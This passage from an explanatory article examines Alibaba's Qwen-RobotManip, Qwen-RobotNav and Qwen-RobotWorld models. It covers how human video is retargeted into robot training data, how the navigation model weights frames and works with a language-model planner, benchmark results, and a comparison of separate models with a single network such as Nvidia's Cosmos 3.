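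However, the policy and the world model used to test it were trained on many of the same scenes. According to the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report*, the world model's training data included AgiBot-World, DROID, RoboMIND and several other datasets also used for Qwen-RobotManip. Such a test would therefore be least reliable in scenes unfamiliar to both models.

### Turning human video into robot data

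About 65 percent of Qwen-RobotManip's training data, or 24,808 hours, began as just 1,933 hours of first-person human video. The developers converted it in four steps, much as the world-model team made its paired videos:

1. **Retargeting.** A program converts the positions of the thumb, index finger and middle finger into a gripper position and opening.
2. **Removing the person.** SAM3, a network that outlines objects named in a text prompt, marks the person's arms. ProPainter, a network for repairing video, fills the gap with background.
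3. **Adding the robot.** Human video gives no position for a robot's base, so a program tries many and keeps the one from which the arm can reach the most key poses. MuJoCo then calculates the joint angles and draws the robot.
4. **Compositing.** Depth Anything v3, a network that estimates distances from pictures, measures how far each part of the scene is from the camera. The program shows the robot wherever it is closer than the scene, and the background everywhere else.

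The first step treats the index and middle fingertips as one "virtual finger" f. If the vectors i, m and h give the positions of the index fingertip, middle fingertip and thumb tip, then

f = 0.7 i + 0.3 m

p = (h + f) / 2

w = ‖h − f‖

where p is the gripper's position and w is its opening. When the thumb and virtual finger are eight centimetres apart around a cup, the gripper opens to eight centimetres and sits halfway between them. The developers also slow the human movements by a factor of about 1.7 to 4, because people move faster than remote-controlled robots.

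They repeat the conversion for 15 pairs of robot arms. If every conversion had worked, this would have given 28,995 hours. About a seventh of that is missing, perhaps because some arms could not reach far enough. The result also shows the same human actions about 13 times with different arms, so it has less variety than its length suggests.

Several of these tools are neural networks, but none predicts how the scene will respond to the robot. A cup may therefore rise in a grip that would not hold it, as in Scene2Robot's videos. The Qwen-RobotManip paper acknowledges that approximate retargeting and flaws in the repaired background limit the quality of the data.

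The data still helped. In a smaller experiment, the developers trained three versions of the model, two of them on a mix of 70 percent robot data and 30 percent other data. These are the success rates in two simulated tests with altered conditions:

| Training data | RoboTwin, hard setting | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 54.7% | 87.1% |
| Robot data and original human video | 55.0% | 88.4% |
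| Robot data and converted human video | 58.7% | 89.0% |

Scene2Robot could replace the compositing step, since it takes similar inputs and would add the missing shadows and reflections. More realistic pictures might help a policy work in real kitchens, but nobody has tested this.

Computing time may be one reason to prefer the simpler method. As estimated earlier, a full-length Scene2Robot run takes four minutes on one graphics processor, and it produces 6.7 seconds of low-resolution video. At that rate, producing all 24,808 hours would take nearly 900,000 processor hours, compared with 2,816 for training the largest version of Qwen-RobotNav. A laboratory could start by converting a hundred hours with each method and training a policy on each set.

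### Qwen-RobotNav

Qwen-RobotNav predicts where a robot or car should go next. Qwen3-VL processes the instruction and the camera images so far, and a small network turns Qwen3-VL's final hidden state into eight waypoints, each with a position (x, y) and a heading. The 4-billion-parameter version takes about 0.2 seconds per prediction, whether on a remote server or on the robot's own computer.

The images pile up as the robot moves, so the program limits the total number of visual tokens and gives recent frames a larger share. Frame t out of T frames, counted from 0, has the weight

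ω(t) = exp(γ · t / (T − 1))

With γ = 2, the newest frame has about 7.4 times the weight of the oldest. A robot following a person needs mostly recent images, while one searching a building must also keep track of the rooms it has checked. Whoever calls the model can therefore change γ and the token limit for each part of a task.

For long tasks, the language model Qwen3.6-Plus acts as the planner. It sends Qwen-RobotNav a sub-goal in words, a mode such as "object search" or "tracking", and settings for the images. When the robot finishes that part, the planner receives a short record of what the robot did and saw, with references to stored images. A notebook keeps lasting conclusions, such as which rooms the robot has searched.

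### A search for a green umbrella

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues demonstrate the system on a real robot. A user thinks they left a green umbrella at a branch of Cotti Coffee and asks the robot to check and to note anything interesting on the way. The table shows the main stages and what a world model might add.

| Stage | What the system did | What a generated forecast could add |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Looked around to establish its position | Little, because the robot needs real observations |
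| Turn 4 | Identified landmarks and decided to turn right | Videos of the available directions |
| Turn 7 | Started crossing the corridor | A check for obstacles along the planned path |
| Turn 21 | Noted an Alibaba logo as a landmark and kept looking for the café | An expected view to compare with the real one |
| End | Reached the café, saw a green umbrella and reported it | Nothing, because a generated umbrella is not evidence of a real one |

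Turn 4 is the easiest place to insert Qwen-RobotWorld. The planner already writes its sub-goals as sentences, so the world model could use them directly as input. But the world model would probably show a café in both directions, as with the kitchen in the earlier hallway example. The planner's map and notebook are more useful here because they contain real information about the building.

The check at turn 7 concerns space the robot can see, so a forecast can draw on more information. However, the forecast would have to follow Qwen-RobotNav's actual waypoints, which Qwen-RobotWorld does not accept. It would also have to be much faster, since Qwen-RobotNav updates its path about five times a second.

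The planner's other tools can detect objects, describe a scene and find things mentioned in a sentence, but none of them generates video. Even so, the system answered 76.7 percent of questions correctly on HM-EQA, a benchmark in which a robot explores a building to find the answers. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 69.2 percent. A world model would therefore have to improve on a planner that already works well.

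VLNVerse would be a good place to test the combination, because Qwen-RobotWorld learned indoor navigation from it and there are published scores for Qwen-RobotNav on it. The largest Qwen-RobotNav reached the goal in 63.8 percent of attempts when given detailed directions and in 46.6 percent when given only a general description of the goal. Researchers could add forecasts to the second test and see whether they narrow the gap.

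### Navigation data from a video generator

Qwen-RobotNav learned partly from generated video. A language model wrote descriptions of walks through homes, offices and streets, and matching instructions. A text-to-video model turned each description into a clip of about five seconds, and a vision-language model filtered out the poor ones. Another network then estimated the camera's path, and a final filter removed paths with impossible jumps or accelerations.

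Extracting actions from video is easier for navigation than for manipulation because the camera's path is also the robot's path. The developers therefore did not need an inverse dynamics model trained for a particular robot. The same method could turn Qwen-RobotWorld's corridor videos into training data.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues don't name the video model, but it seems unlikely to be Qwen-RobotWorld. They name Qwen-Image-Edit, which made their simulated pictures look more realistic, and would have had good reason to name their company's own world model too. Qwen-RobotWorld is still possible, since it also learned to generate video from text alone. Either way, the method supplied only 40,000 of the 15.6 million training samples, and they did not test whether those samples helped.

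### Tools that could be combined

Qwen's launch announcement, reposted by traeai (2026), describes each model as "independently useful" and says the three "could be composed as physical-world tools". This presents combining them as a possibility, which is closer to the technical reports than to the press accounts of robots rehearsing their movements. Alibaba's pilot customers may be combining the models, but the launch coverage does not say so.

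TechNode notes that each model links language to a type of physical action. This would make a first experiment in combining them fairly easy. Qwen-RobotManip's training includes describing the next step in words, such as "Pull the silver drawer handle away from the cabinet." Qwen-RobotWorld could generate a video from that sentence, and a vision-language model could check the video for problems before the arm moved. The arm could still take a different path from the one in the video.

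For now, Qwen-RobotManip deals with failure by trying again. In one real-world test, an object fell twice, and the model picked it up again each time and succeeded on the third attempt. Its developers saw similar behaviour in pouring, folding and wiping. Trying again is quicker than generating a video, and it uses the actual outcome rather than a predicted one. A video preview would be most valuable when the robot can't try again, for instance when the arm might knock over a full glass.

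### Three models or one network

AI Beat (2026) contrasts the suite with Cosmos 3, which Nvidia released about ten days earlier. Cosmos 3 combines reasoning, video prediction and action in one network with 64 billion parameters. Qwen-RobotManip and Qwen-RobotNav each combine reasoning and action too, so the two companies' designs differ mainly in whether video prediction is part of the same network.

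The best argument for generating video and movements in one network is that each can shape the other, so the forecast and the action can match. In Alibaba's suite, the main link between the two would be a sentence, so Qwen-RobotWorld might show a gripper lifting a cup by its rim while Qwen-RobotManip reached for the side. Learning to predict video can also make a policy better, as the GreenWAM experiments suggest.

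Qwen-RobotManip also provides some support for shared training. Removing the general vision-language tasks from its first training stage lowered success in the hard RoboTwin setting from 62.6 to 54.4 percent. However, that experiment concerned language and images, so it does not show that adding video prediction would help.

Separate models are easier to replace. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues switched the planner from Qwen3.5-Plus to Qwen3.6-Plus and kept the same navigation model, accuracy on HM-EQA rose from 74.1 to 76.7 percent. Separate models can also be small enough to run on the robot, and each can use the action format that suits its job. A single network doesn't have to be huge, though. Cosmos 3 also comes in smaller versions, and other researchers turned one of them into a policy for a humanoid.

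Alibaba's reports allow two rough comparisons with models that predict the future. On LIBERO-Plus, Qwen-RobotManip succeeded in 89.0 percent of attempts, compared with 82.2 percent for Cosmos Policy, which Nvidia and its partners built from an earlier video model. On a standard test of following directions through buildings, Qwen-RobotNav reached the goal in 72.1 percent of attempts and AstraNav-World, a navigation system with a world model, in 67.9 percent. These results show that a policy can do very well without generating video, but not which design is better, because the models also differ in size and training data. A fair test would train both designs on the same recordings with the same amount of computing.
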